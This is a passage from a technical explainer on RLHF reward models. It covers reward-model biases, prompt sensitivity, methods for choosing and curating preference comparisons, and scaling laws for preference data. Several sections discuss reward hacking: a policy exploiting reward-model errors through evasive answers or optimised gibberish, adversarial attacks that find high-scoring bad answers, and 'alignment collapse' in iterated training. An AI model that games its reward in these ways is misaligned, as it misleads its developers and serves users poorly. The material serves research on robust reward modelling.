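In both models, the average token scored about ten points below the best ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a ten-point gap means the higher-scoring answer should be preferred more than 99.99% of the time. Preference data contain almost no one-token nonsense, but these reward models still learned to score most of it far below a sensible answer.

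The bottom of the ranking was less orderly. The Llama-based model's lowest-scoring tokens included the word "homosexuals" among code fragments, and the Gemma-based model's included "blacks" and the harmless word "pathologist" among slurs and words for violence. The Gemma-based model therefore scored many meaningless tokens above ordinary words for people.

Christian and colleagues think that the Gemma-based model's low scores reflect training against harmful answers, and that the Llama-based model's reflect training for helpfulness. They suggest that words for minority groups score low because those words appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data. They did not have the information needed to test these explanations.

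To measure disagreement, they used a list of about 7,500 people, things and concepts from EloEverything, a website where more than 12,000 users had made 1.8 million comparisons. They had each reward model score every item as an answer to which was the greatest, then ranked the list by score. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.55 between two reward models, which means they agreed on the order of about 78% of pairs. The average between a reward model and the website's users was 0.29, or agreement on about 65% of pairs.

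Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The models' rankings had a correlation of 0.19 with the users' rankings among the users' hundred favourite items, but only 0.08 among their hundred least favourite. "Black people" ranked about 200th among users and about 6,600th on average among the models. Some disagreement between users and models is natural, because the website's users are probably not representative of the public and they saw pictures that the models didn't. Disagreements among the models are harder to justify, because they all came from the same leaderboard.

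### What changes when the prompt changes

In the vocabulary study, Christian and colleagues also tested how the prompt affects scores. Words with positive meanings tended to score higher when they asked for the best thing ever, and words with negative meanings tended to score higher when they asked for the worst. Changing that one word reversed the pattern, so these models' scores depend at least partly on the prompt.

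Many tokens scored low for both questions, as meaningless text should. A few scored high for both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. High scores under opposite prompts suggest that much of the reward does not depend on the prompt, and a policy could exploit this by giving evasive answers to many kinds of questions.

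*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* extended the test to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. On the positive versions, an average of five of the ten highest-scoring tokens in the Gemma-based models concerned relationships, such as "love" and "compassion", and none concerned individual achievement or freedom. In the Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 concerned relationships and 2.3 concerned individual achievement or freedom.

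When the researchers trained their own reward models on 77,000 comparisons, the difference between Gemma and Llama narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. If everyday words such as "love" need that many, the scores of code fragments and broken words, which hardly ever appear in comparisons, probably stay closer to where the base model put them.

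Meaningless tokens cause a different problem for implicit reward models, which compute a reward from the logarithm of the ratio between two language models' probabilities. Suppose one model gives a junk token a probability of 10⁻¹² and the other gives it 10⁻⁹. The logarithm of the ratio is 6.9, although both models would almost never write the token. For a real word with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, it is only 1.1. The researchers had this problem when they compared base models, and solved it by multiplying each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. The junk token's value drops to about 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the real word's to 0.44. This makes the comparison readable, but it doesn't change the reward an implicit reward model would give the junk token in training.

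### Why a test on random text is not enough

Scoring every possible answer is practical only for one-token answers. Gemma's vocabulary allows about 65 billion two-token answers, so researchers have to sample or search for anything longer. Sampling and searching can give opposite impressions of the same reward model. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report that random tokens averaged −3.4 on a leading reward model, compared with 17.5 for good answers, but meaningless text found by optimisation scored above the good answers.

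The model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which also does well on RM-Bench, where the wrong answers are only slightly wrong. Energy would not have flagged the meaningless text, because very high scores give very low energy, which is supposed to indicate familiar text.

The random test used 800 strings of 2,048 tokens, and none of them scored above the good answer to the same prompt. We can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.4% of such strings would score above that answer. But 0.4% of all strings of that length is still a number with more than 10,000 digits. Random sampling is a good way to estimate the average score of meaningless text, but we learn almost nothing from it about the highest scores, which are the target of optimisation. A low average on random text is therefore no evidence that a reward model scores all meaningless text low.

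## Which comparisons to collect

Each comparison also affects the scores of similar answers, so choosing comparisons means choosing which kinds of answer the training data will constrain. If a reward model sometimes scores gibberish too high, it would learn almost nothing from most of the gibberish added to its training data as rejected answers, because of how the training loss works.

### How much one comparison teaches

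The Bradley–Terry loss pushes the two scores in a pair apart with strength 1 − σ(d), where d is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's.

| Lead of the preferred answer, d | Strength of the push |
|---|---|
| −2 (the model ranks the pair wrongly) | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.0025 |

Training pushes the two scores in a pair apart about 180 times less when the lead is 6 than when it is 0.2. With a lead of ten points, roughly what Christian and colleagues found between the best one-token answers and the average token, the push is about 10,000 times weaker. Nearly all the learning therefore soon comes from close or misranked pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this "implicit hard-example mining", since the loss concentrates on difficult pairs without anyone selecting them.

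Easy pairs are still useful. If training on other comparisons later raised the score of some gibberish to 2 above that of a good answer, the push from that pair would return to 0.88. A small number of easy pairs can therefore help keep the scores of such text low without much computing time, while a million of them would mostly waste it.

There is also a statistical reason to prefer close pairs. Sun and colleagues give a bound on the error in an estimated score difference that contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is roughly the probability that one of the answers wins. The factor is 4 when the answers are evenly matched and about 405 when one scores 6 higher than the other.

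However, Zhao warns that labels for very similar answers may be noisy and expensive. Evenly split labels train the reward model to score two answers alike, which is correct if they are equally good but wrong if one contains an error that raters overlook.

There is a second difficulty with near misses, which Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) describe in *When Distance Distracts*. The size of a training update depends on the push and also on the distance between the network's representations of the two answers:

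size of update ≤ (1 − σ(d)) × k × ‖h(preferred) − h(rejected)‖,

where k depends on the network. For the output layer alone, the two sides are equal with k = 1. Suppose a near miss leads the correct answer by 0.2, and the distance between them is 1. The update to the output layer has size 0.55. A refusal and a harmful answer might be 10 apart, and even if the model already ranks them correctly by 1 point, their update has size 2.7. The pair that the model gets wrong then has about a fifth of the influence of the pair that it gets right.

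Xie and colleagues confirmed the effect by grouping pairs with nearly the same score gap. Within each group, updates grew with distance. Their correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance divided by that pair's distance. They tested it with two small base models and two datasets of 80,000 comparisons. Accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which contains many near misses, rose by 3 to 8 percentage points, and the overall average rose by 1 to 2. Reweighting can't add knowledge that the network lacks, and on RM-Bench's hard pairings, one of the models improved only from 29.5% to 32.5%.

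### Five sources of answers

Developers can get the answers for their comparisons from five main sources, which anchor different regions.

| Source | What it anchors | Main cost | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current policy | Answers the policy writes now | New labels whenever the policy changes | Rare answers, and flaws common to every sample |
| Many different models | A wider range of fluent answers | Labels, and running the other models | Preference for one model's style |
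| Other prompts | Off-topic answers | Longer training, but no new labels | Near misses and text that is not language |
| Edited copies | Near misses | A strong language model to write and check edits | Errors that the editing model misses |
| Adversarial search | Bad answers with high scores | About three times the computing of ordinary RLHF | Errors common to the reward models used in the search |

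Two samples from the current policy tend to be similar in quality and style, so they make close pairs, and any mistakes in them are ones the policy makes. Training on these samples also reduces C, the factor by which an average error can grow when the policy moves away from the training data. If half of the training answers come from the new policy, no answer can be more than twice as common under that policy as in the data, so C can't exceed √2. In the earlier example at β = 0.5, C would fall from 23.7 to about 1.3.

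This calculation assumes that the prompts stay the same. Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in answers. Collecting new answers to old prompts therefore doesn't address the change in prompts when users ask new kinds of question.

Sampling is also likely to miss answers the policy rarely writes. If the policy writes a new, correct proof once in a million attempts, 100,000 comparisons of two answers each have only an 18% chance of including one. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the example of novel proofs to argue for deliberately encouraging unusual answers.

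Collecting answers from many models widens the range. If ten models each supply a tenth of the answers, C can't exceed √10, or about 3.2, for any of the ten, but this limit doesn't apply to other policies. Tang and colleagues describe such mixtures as standard practice. A reward model trained on a mixture may learn to recognise the stronger model's style, but including pairs in which both answers come from the same model makes this shortcut less useful.

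### Borrowing answers from other prompts: RRM

Off-topic answers are easy to find, because every answer in a dataset is off topic for almost every other prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) based a training method on this in *RRM* (robust reward model) and applied it to each of 700,000 comparisons from public sources.

1. **Shuffle the dataset twice.** Placing the two shuffled copies beside the original gives each example two random partners. Suppose the original example is about the colour of the sky, and its partners are about baking bread and writing to a professor. Together they contain three prompts and six answers.
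2. **List the possible comparisons.** Six answers form 15 pairs, and each pair can go with any of the three prompts, which makes 45 triplets of a prompt and two answers.
3. **Label them by rule.** If both answers belong to the prompt, the original label stands. If only one does, that one wins. If neither does, the label is a tie.
4. **Keep the triplets with the original prompt.** For the sky question there are 15: the original comparison, eight in which an answer about the sky beats a borrowed one, and six ties between borrowed answers. Each original comparison therefore yields 14 new ones.
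5. **Remove the easy ones.** The researchers first trained an ordinary reward model. They ran it on a random half of the new comparisons, and kept those where its predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the target of 1, 0 or, for a tie, 0.5.

The new comparisons work because the answer alone doesn't predict the label. Before filtering, each answer wins four comparisons under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts. Training on these pairs therefore doesn't reinforce a preference for long answers, bold type or a cheerful opening, and nobody has to identify these biases in advance.

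The researchers checked 4.9 million supposedly obvious comparisons, including ties, and the filter kept the roughly 1.7 million on which the ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by 0.2 or more. When a comparison had a winner, the filter removed it if the model already ranked the pair correctly with a score lead above about 1.4, because such pairs have little further effect on training.

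Liu and colleagues used a ranking model, built on Gemma-2-9b-it, that reads both answers together. The method raised the model's RewardBench average from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on difficult chat questions rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. They also planted a bias by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred answers. In best-of-n selection, the new model picked fewer answers containing the phrase than the ordinary model did.

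The gains carried over to policies trained with DPO on answers labelled by each reward model. The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and answers became almost 30% shorter. A method that corrects only for length reached 48.3%, so removing the preference for long answers probably accounts for much of the improvement. Without the ties, the win rate was 51.7%, so they contributed little.

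RRM needs no new labels, but the final training set was more than three times as large as the original. The borrowed answers are also fluent, so the labels still provide almost no information about how gibberish should score. These pairs don't teach the model to detect a single wrong word either, because an answer about bread differs from an answer about the sky in almost everything.

### Editing one quality at a time: CROME

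*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents CROME, a method aimed at these finer differences. It divides an answer's features into causal ones, which make the answer better or worse, and spurious ones, such as length, which only accompany good answers in the data. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, writes a rubric of the causal features that matter for the task, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and then edits existing answers.

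**Upgraded and degraded answers.** The model rewrites a weak answer to improve one item on the list, or a strong answer to make one item worse, and tries to change nothing else. For example, it might make the explanation of the sky less accurate but keep it just as clear. The better version is always the preferred answer in the comparison.

**Ties under an irrelevant prompt.** Editing one quality of an answer often changes another. For example, making an answer clearer may also make it longer. The researchers therefore put pairs of original and edited answers under an unrelated prompt and label each pair a tie. If the prompt asks how to bake bread and neither answer helps, the longer one should get no credit for its length.

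For a tie between answers whose scores differ by d, the loss is

tie loss = −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)].

The loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The gradient pulling the scores together has size |σ(d) − ½|, where d is the difference between them. This is 0.38 at a difference of 2 and almost 0.5 at 6, so ties affect training most when the scores are far apart, the opposite of ordinary comparisons.

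As in RRM, a filter keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks wrongly or with low confidence. Srivastava and colleagues compared the two methods using the same public preference data. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for scalar reward models built on Gemma-2-9B.

| Training | Average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 79.1 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
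| RRM | 83.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| CROME | 85.5 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

The largest difference is in safety, possibly because RRM ranks any answer written for a prompt above one borrowed from another prompt. This assumes that even the rejected answer is acceptable, but for a question about building a weapon, the rejected answer may be the instructions, which RRM would rank above a harmless recipe. CROME's edited pairs instead compare two versions of an answer to the same question. RRM did better on difficult chat, however. It also improved reasoning here, so the method doesn't always reduce reasoning performance as it did in its original experiment.

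On reWordBench, which paraphrases answers or adds irrelevant text and code, the ranking-model version of CROME also scored higher on 21 of 23 kinds of change. When GPT-4 compared the answers that each reward model chose from 32 candidates, it picked CROME's choice 45% of the time and the ordinary model's 22%. The rest were ties.

The results depend on which model does the editing. The ranking model averaged 87.8% on RewardBench with Gemini as the editor and 85.2% with the smaller, openly available Gemma-3-27B, which is still clearly above the 80.6% to 81.2% from ordinary training. But an error missing from the rubric never appears in the edited pairs, and a faulty edit can produce a false label.

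### Training on answers found by attack

None of these sources looks specifically for bad answers that score high. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a second policy to find them. This attacker uses the reward model under attack, r₁, and another reward model, r₂. Its reward for an answer y to prompt x is

r₁(x, y) − λ r₂(x, y), if r₁(x, y) is above the average for ordinary answers to x,

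and a much lower amount otherwise. The attacker therefore learns to write answers that the first model scores well and the second scores very low. The weight λ has to be large. When the researchers weighted the models equally, the attacker's success rate under a strict test fell from 93% to 16%.

The second model is used in place of a human judge, but this works only in extreme cases. Disagreement between the two reward models had almost no correlation with the gold reward among ordinary answers (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation among the attacker's answers (−0.70). Bukharin and colleagues therefore keep one of the attacker's answers only if the disagreement is unusually large. They pair it with an above-average answer from the ordinary policy and label the attacker's answer as worse.

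The researchers added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attacks stopped succeeding. In training on real preference data, a policy using the resulting reward model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one using an ordinary reward model. Training was also more stable than with RRM, though the researchers found RRM a strong competitor and consider it compatible with their method.

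The average RewardBench score rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, but a benchmark of ordinary answers is a poor measure of a method that repairs rare errors. The best gold reward reached in training also rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality didn't collapse later.

Two rounds took 672 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Using more than about 1,000 pairs made results worse, probably because the attacker's answers are too alike. The automatic labels also need checking, since people confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks they judged on three released reward models as successful. If both reward models overrate the same kind of answer, the search won't find it.

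### Why developers have to collect again

Even fresh comparisons go out of date as reinforcement learning changes the policy's answers. An old response is to keep collecting new ones. Anthropic did this for an early version of Claude in 2022, partly because the existing data contained too few high-scoring answers, and Meta did it for Llama 2 in 2023. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) cites both as evidence that repeated collection can improve a model considerably.

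Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how to organise repeated rounds of labelling and training. In each of four rounds, they sampled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from the latest policy, labelled the pairs with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, fitted a new proxy reward model and trained the policy against it.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave much better results than using only the newest ones or sampling a fixed number from the whole history. Starting each round from the original fine-tuned policy was safest, though it limited how far the policy could improve. A policy carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Most methods gained little after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. The policy had only 410 million parameters and the proxy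 reward models at most 160 million, so the number of useful rounds may well differ for large models.

Old comparisons can still be useful after the policy changes. Suppose the reward model overrates answers that open with a compliment, and the policy learns to open every answer that way. Both answers in each new pair then contain a compliment, so its effect on the score difference cancels and the labels can't correct the mistake. Older pairs in which only one answer has the compliment can still correct it. Developers could also compare the current policy's answers with those of an earlier policy.

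*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses a more general version of this loop. The policy's answers determine what the next reward model learns, but ordinary reinforcement learning optimises only their current scores. The researchers derive the missing term, which measures how training on an answer would change later scores. Leaving it out can cause "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits an error in the reward model and retraining on the resulting answers strengthens that error. In their small-scale experiments, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. Adding a penalty based on the missing term prevented collapse, including in a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

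More frequent collection can save a great many labels. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared several schedules at Google DeepMind, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and a simulated rater built on Gemini 1.5 Pro:

- **Offline:** collect all the comparisons from the original policy, then train once.
- **Periodic:** after every 25,600 comparisons, retrain the reward model and the policy on everything so far, and sample from the new policy.
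- **Online:** update both models after every 64 comparisons.
- **Online with exploration:** also estimate how uncertain the reward model is, and use that to choose which answers to compare.

The last method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training on 200,000. Fresh answers account for only part of this tenfold reduction, because the method also chooses more informative pairs and changes the policy update to prevent a collapse seen in earlier online methods. The researchers extrapolate to a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons. The same simulated rater supplied the labels and judged the final policies, so the experiment doesn't show how well the reduction would hold with people, who can't always label 64 pairs and wait for the next batch.

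Other recent systems use the same cycle. *LLM-Auction* (2025), a method for placing advertisements in a language model's answers, alternates between refitting the reward model on user feedback and updating the policy. At every training step, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) updates a model that scores written critiques, then uses its scores. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes an approach that needs fewer resources. It gives the reward model the policy's internal states so that its scoring can adapt as the policy changes.

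Developers who can't collect comparisons continuously need to know when the ones they have are out of date. In their 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues recommend watching for shifts in the distribution of scores, growing disagreement between checks, and answers with unusually high scores but little independent support. A more direct test is to have people label 200 new pairs from the current policy and measure how often the reward model agrees with the labels. At 70% agreement, the standard error is about three percentage points, so agreement ten points lower than on the original data would be a clear reason to collect again.

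## How many comparisons are needed

Recent reward models differ widely in how much data they were trained on. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) was trained on 82,000 comparisons, while those in *Skywork-Reward-V2* were trained on 26 million, more than 300 times as many. To decide how many comparisons to collect, a developer needs to know how much additional ones will improve the policy. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for this, but in September 2026 Aouad and colleagues proposed one and tested it.

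### The most that comparisons can buy

The theory assumes a large pool of possible answers, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes each answer in the pool a candidate with probability p. Developers choose M pairs of answers, without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come up, and get a label for each pair. A policy then uses the labels, in any way at all, to pick a candidate. Aouad and colleagues prove that

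gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The gain is the average true reward of the policy's picks minus that of a reference policy that picks without regard to reward. K is the largest KL divergence allowed between the two policies, in nats, and the logarithm is natural. Because the formula takes a minimum, the gain is limited by how far the policy may move from the reference or by how much it can learn from the data, whichever limit is tighter.

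Suppose p = 0.01 and K = 5. With 3,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is log 61, or 4.1. This is less than K, so the number of comparisons sets the limit, and the gain can't exceed 2.9σ. With 30,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 6.4, which is more than K, so K sets the limit at √10 σ, or 3.2σ. More comparisons can't raise this limit unless the policy is also allowed to move further.

**The limit from divergence.** The reference policy picks without regard to reward, so the reward R of its pick is normally distributed around μ, and the average of e^(t(R − μ)) is e^(t²σ²/2) for any positive number t. A general inequality connects the two policies. For any quantity f, the average of f under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the reference policy. Setting f = t(R − μ) gives

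t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

**The limit from data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average at most 2pM of these are candidates for the prompt. The labels reveal nothing about any other answer, so its expected reward stays at μ. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, where Z is the largest value of R − μ among the compared candidates, or zero if none of them is above average. Now e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over those candidates, so its average is at most

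1 + 2pM e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) e^(t²σ²/2).

By Jensen's inequality, e raised to the average of tZ is no larger than the average of e^(tZ). Taking logarithms gives t × gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2. This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of t gives gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Comparing more answers is like drawing more numbers from a normal distribution and keeping the largest, which grows very slowly with the number of draws.

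Developers can come close to this limit with a simple scheme: they take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which reveals the full ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, they can rank 774 answers. For large K and M, picking the best candidate from such a ranking achieves at least about 71% of the limit. If the labels are noisy, ranking the answers by their share of wins gives the same rate of growth. The two limits are equal when K = log(1 + 2pM), so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of divergence.

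### Testing the formula on language models

In their experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Aouad and colleagues fitted proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They used 300 comparisons per prompt and varied the number of prompts from two to 1,000, which gave datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each dataset size, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n achieved on the 128 test prompts with any n up to 8,192. They repeated this with the formula for the best KL-penalised policy, applied to the same answers.

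They then fitted curves of the form a + b f(M) to data from ten dataset sizes. Four choices of f gave these results for the smallest proxy with best-of-n and error-free labels. An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Form of f(M) | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

Across all three proxies and both methods, √(log M) fitted the results with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. When the researchers randomly reversed about a third of the labels for the two smaller proxies, R² fell slightly to 0.95–0.96. Plain log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy, and marginally better when its labels were noisy. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the two larger proxies with clean labels.

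The next table shows what the curve implies for a budget, assuming 50 cents a label.

| Comparisons | √(log M) | Increase | Cost of the added labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.83 | | |
| 30,000 | 3.21 | 0.38 | $13,500 |
| 300,000 | 3.55 | 0.34 | $135,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 3.86 | 0.31 | $1,350,000 |

Each tenfold increase requires ten times as many new comparisons as the one before, and the gain is about a tenth smaller. The last row lies outside the range of the experiment.

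### What the good fit shows

The theory assumes that each answer's reward is independent of every other's, which rules out learning about one answer from another. Reward models are useful because they can do this. Suppose that reward depended only on length, and that developers didn't know whether longer answers were better or worse. A single error-free comparison would then tell them how to rank every answer in the pool. With M = 1 and p = 1, the formula would still cap the gain at σ√(2 log 3), or about 1.5σ. The limit from divergence would still hold in this example, because its proof doesn't assume independence between answers, but the limit from data would fail.

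The experiment violates this assumption. All the test prompts were new, so none of the compared answers was a candidate for any of them. Taken literally, this makes p zero, so log(1 + 2pM) is also zero and no gain is possible. But the proxies did improve on the reference policy, so they must have applied something learned from some answers to others. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalise across prompts. This makes the formula easier to reconcile with the result, but it leaves no way to measure p beforehand.

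The fit also can't rule out curves that nobody tried. All four candidates grow without limit, but gains might level off. Over ten sizes spaced like those in the experiment, the curve a − b/M^0.1, which has a ceiling, matches a + b√(log M) with an R² of 0.998. Power laws have described other aspects of reward models just as well. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) fits them to validation loss as model size and computing grow, with R² values of about 0.99.

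The number of prompts also increased with the number of comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show what 300,000 comparisons on two prompts would achieve. The benefit may have come largely from the variety of prompts. Finally, the researchers used the gold reward to find the best n. Developers without a gold model may optimise too little or too much and get less improvement than the curve suggests.

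The result is therefore good evidence that returns diminish quickly between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of one kind, but much weaker evidence for the proof's mechanism or about what would happen with 26 million.

### When answers share features

The opposite assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, so that only the weights have to be learned. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that with n comparisons the error in the weights is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

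C √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where C is a constant. With 4,096 features, and ignoring the small term in δ, the square root is 1.17 for 3,000 comparisons, 0.37 for 30,000 and 0.12 for 300,000. Each tenfold increase divides the bound by 3.2. Under this assumption, more comparisons close a gap to the best possible policy, and most of the gap can close fairly soon.

However, this error leaves out mistakes about features that never differ within a pair, such as whether the text is language at all. Zhu and colleagues also prove that if you always choose the highest-scoring answer, the expected shortfall in true reward can stay at 0.1 or more no matter how large n is. This happens because an answer that rarely appears in the comparisons can get too high a score by chance. Under the same conditions, if a pessimistic method lowers the scores of poorly covered answers, the shortfall shrinks in proportion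 to 1/√n.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, January 2026) gives a bound that doesn't depend on the number of features. It also assumes a linear reward, but its n counts training prompts and it takes the true rewards as known. The bound therefore describes how well a policy carries over to new prompts and can't be converted into a number of labels. It requires feature coverage, which means that the features of any answer to any prompt must be a combination of directions in which the training answers vary, plus a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The policy's shortfall is then of order n^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors. Simulations with 24 and 32 features agreed with this rate.

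The coverage condition is hard to meet because it applies to every answer, including ones the policy almost never writes. If a feature hardly varies among the training answers, the constant in the bound becomes very large, so the rate may have little practical use.

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) shows that a KL penalty reduces the data needed when the reference policy covers the answers well enough. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) cites a later result that the number of samples needed to reach a shortfall of ε is proportional to 1/ε. Halving the shortfall would then take twice as many samples, compared with four times as many at the n^(−1/2) rate.

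Real reward models lie between independent rewards and perfectly known features. Both theories imply diminishing returns from comparisons of the same kind.

### Skywork-Reward-V2: 40 million comparisons, 26 million kept

The largest public test of scale suggests that the quality of labels matters at least as much as their number. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. In over 99% of them, language models had written the prompts, the answers or both. Simply pooling such data doesn't work well. A reward model trained on all the popular open datasets together averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, compared with 69.4 for one trained on the best single dataset.

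The researchers curated the data in two stages. The first stage had eight rounds and produced about a million comparisons. In this stage, people carefully checked a small set of labels. The researchers tested the current reward model on this set and, for each pair it got wrong, retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

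Stage two used no people. The researchers trained one reward model only on human-checked labels. They kept a comparison from the pool if its label matched that model's output and also matched the output of either the language-model judges or the best reward model from stage one. In a sample, people agreed with 86% of the labels this process kept and 92% of those it reversed.

The table gives average benchmark scores from stage one, for an early version of the project.

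| Training data | Before round one | After round eight |
|---|---|---|
| Uncurated comparisons | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus discarded comparisons with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

In stage two, another 12 million uncurated comparisons did not raise the score above the initial model's, whereas curated comparisons brought the largest gains of the project. The researchers note that this partly agrees with WorldPM, another 2025 study, in which more data helped with objective preferences but not with subjective ones.

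About 290,000 curated comparisons were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on all 26 million comparisons averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Adding discarded comparisons with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6, so many of the original labels were probably wrong.

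These scores can't confirm or refute the square-root-logarithmic law, because curation changed the data's quality as well as its quantity, and because benchmark accuracy isn't the same as the gain from optimisation. But the better reward model did produce a better policy. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks when the researchers trained it against the new 8-billion-parameter reward model, and 34.4 when they used an older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters.

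Fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents per label. For planning, the researchers assume 50 cents for a human label, 5 cents for one from guided language models and 1 cent for an automatic check. At those prices, $50,000 would pay for 50,000 human labels, 300,000 language-model labels and a million automatic checks together.

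### Getting more from each comparison

Wrong labels can greatly increase the number of comparisons needed. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that error rates in common preference datasets range from minor to nearly 50%, the level at which labels carry no information. If a share ρ of labels is reversed at random, the expected difference between wins and losses is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ, and estimating a small score gap equally well takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many labels. An error rate of 10% requires about 1.6 times as many, 25% requires four times and 40% requires 25 times. Collecting more labels doesn't remove consistent errors, such as a preference for longer answers.

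Which pairs are labeled also matters. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from a pool of 30 language models for about 60,000 prompts and tested rules for choosing one pair per prompt to label. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each resulting dataset.

| How the pair was chosen | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% |
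| Two answers likely to be strong (two methods) | 51.4% and 52.0% |
| The largest plausible gap in quality | 62.9% |
| Always the same small and large Qwen models | 39.0% |

Reward models trained on about 40,000 well-chosen pairs matched those trained on the full, unselected dataset. Policies trained with DPO needed only 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, so a saving measured on a policy may not apply to a reward model. Random pairs did rather well, which Melikidze and colleagues take to mean that variety matters more for reward models than a large gap in quality between the two answers.

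The Bradley–Terry loss concentrates on close pairs, but a reward model learns more from them only if their labels are right. This may explain the poor results for pairs of strong answers. A language model supplied the labels here by scoring each answer from 1 to 5, and it probably made more mistakes when the answers were similar.

Developers can also record more about each comparison than which response won. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses agreement between raters to estimate how strong a preference is, and matches ordinary training with about 30% fewer comparisons. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a model trained with DPO on a selected tenth of the prompts in a human-labelled dataset scored slightly higher on one chat benchmark than a model trained on all of them (30.3 versus 28.8).

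### Deciding whether to buy more

Developers who already have some comparisons can estimate the value of more before paying for them. Suppose a company has 40,000.

1. Check whether the reward model is what limits the policy. Apply best-of-n with increasing n and have people judge the selected answers. If quality is still rising at the largest n the company can afford, more optimisation may help without any new labels. If it has peaked and started to fall, better comparisons are more likely to help.

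2. Have careful raters recheck 200 of the existing labels. If a quarter turn out to be wrong, correcting the labels could be worth as much as collecting four times the data.

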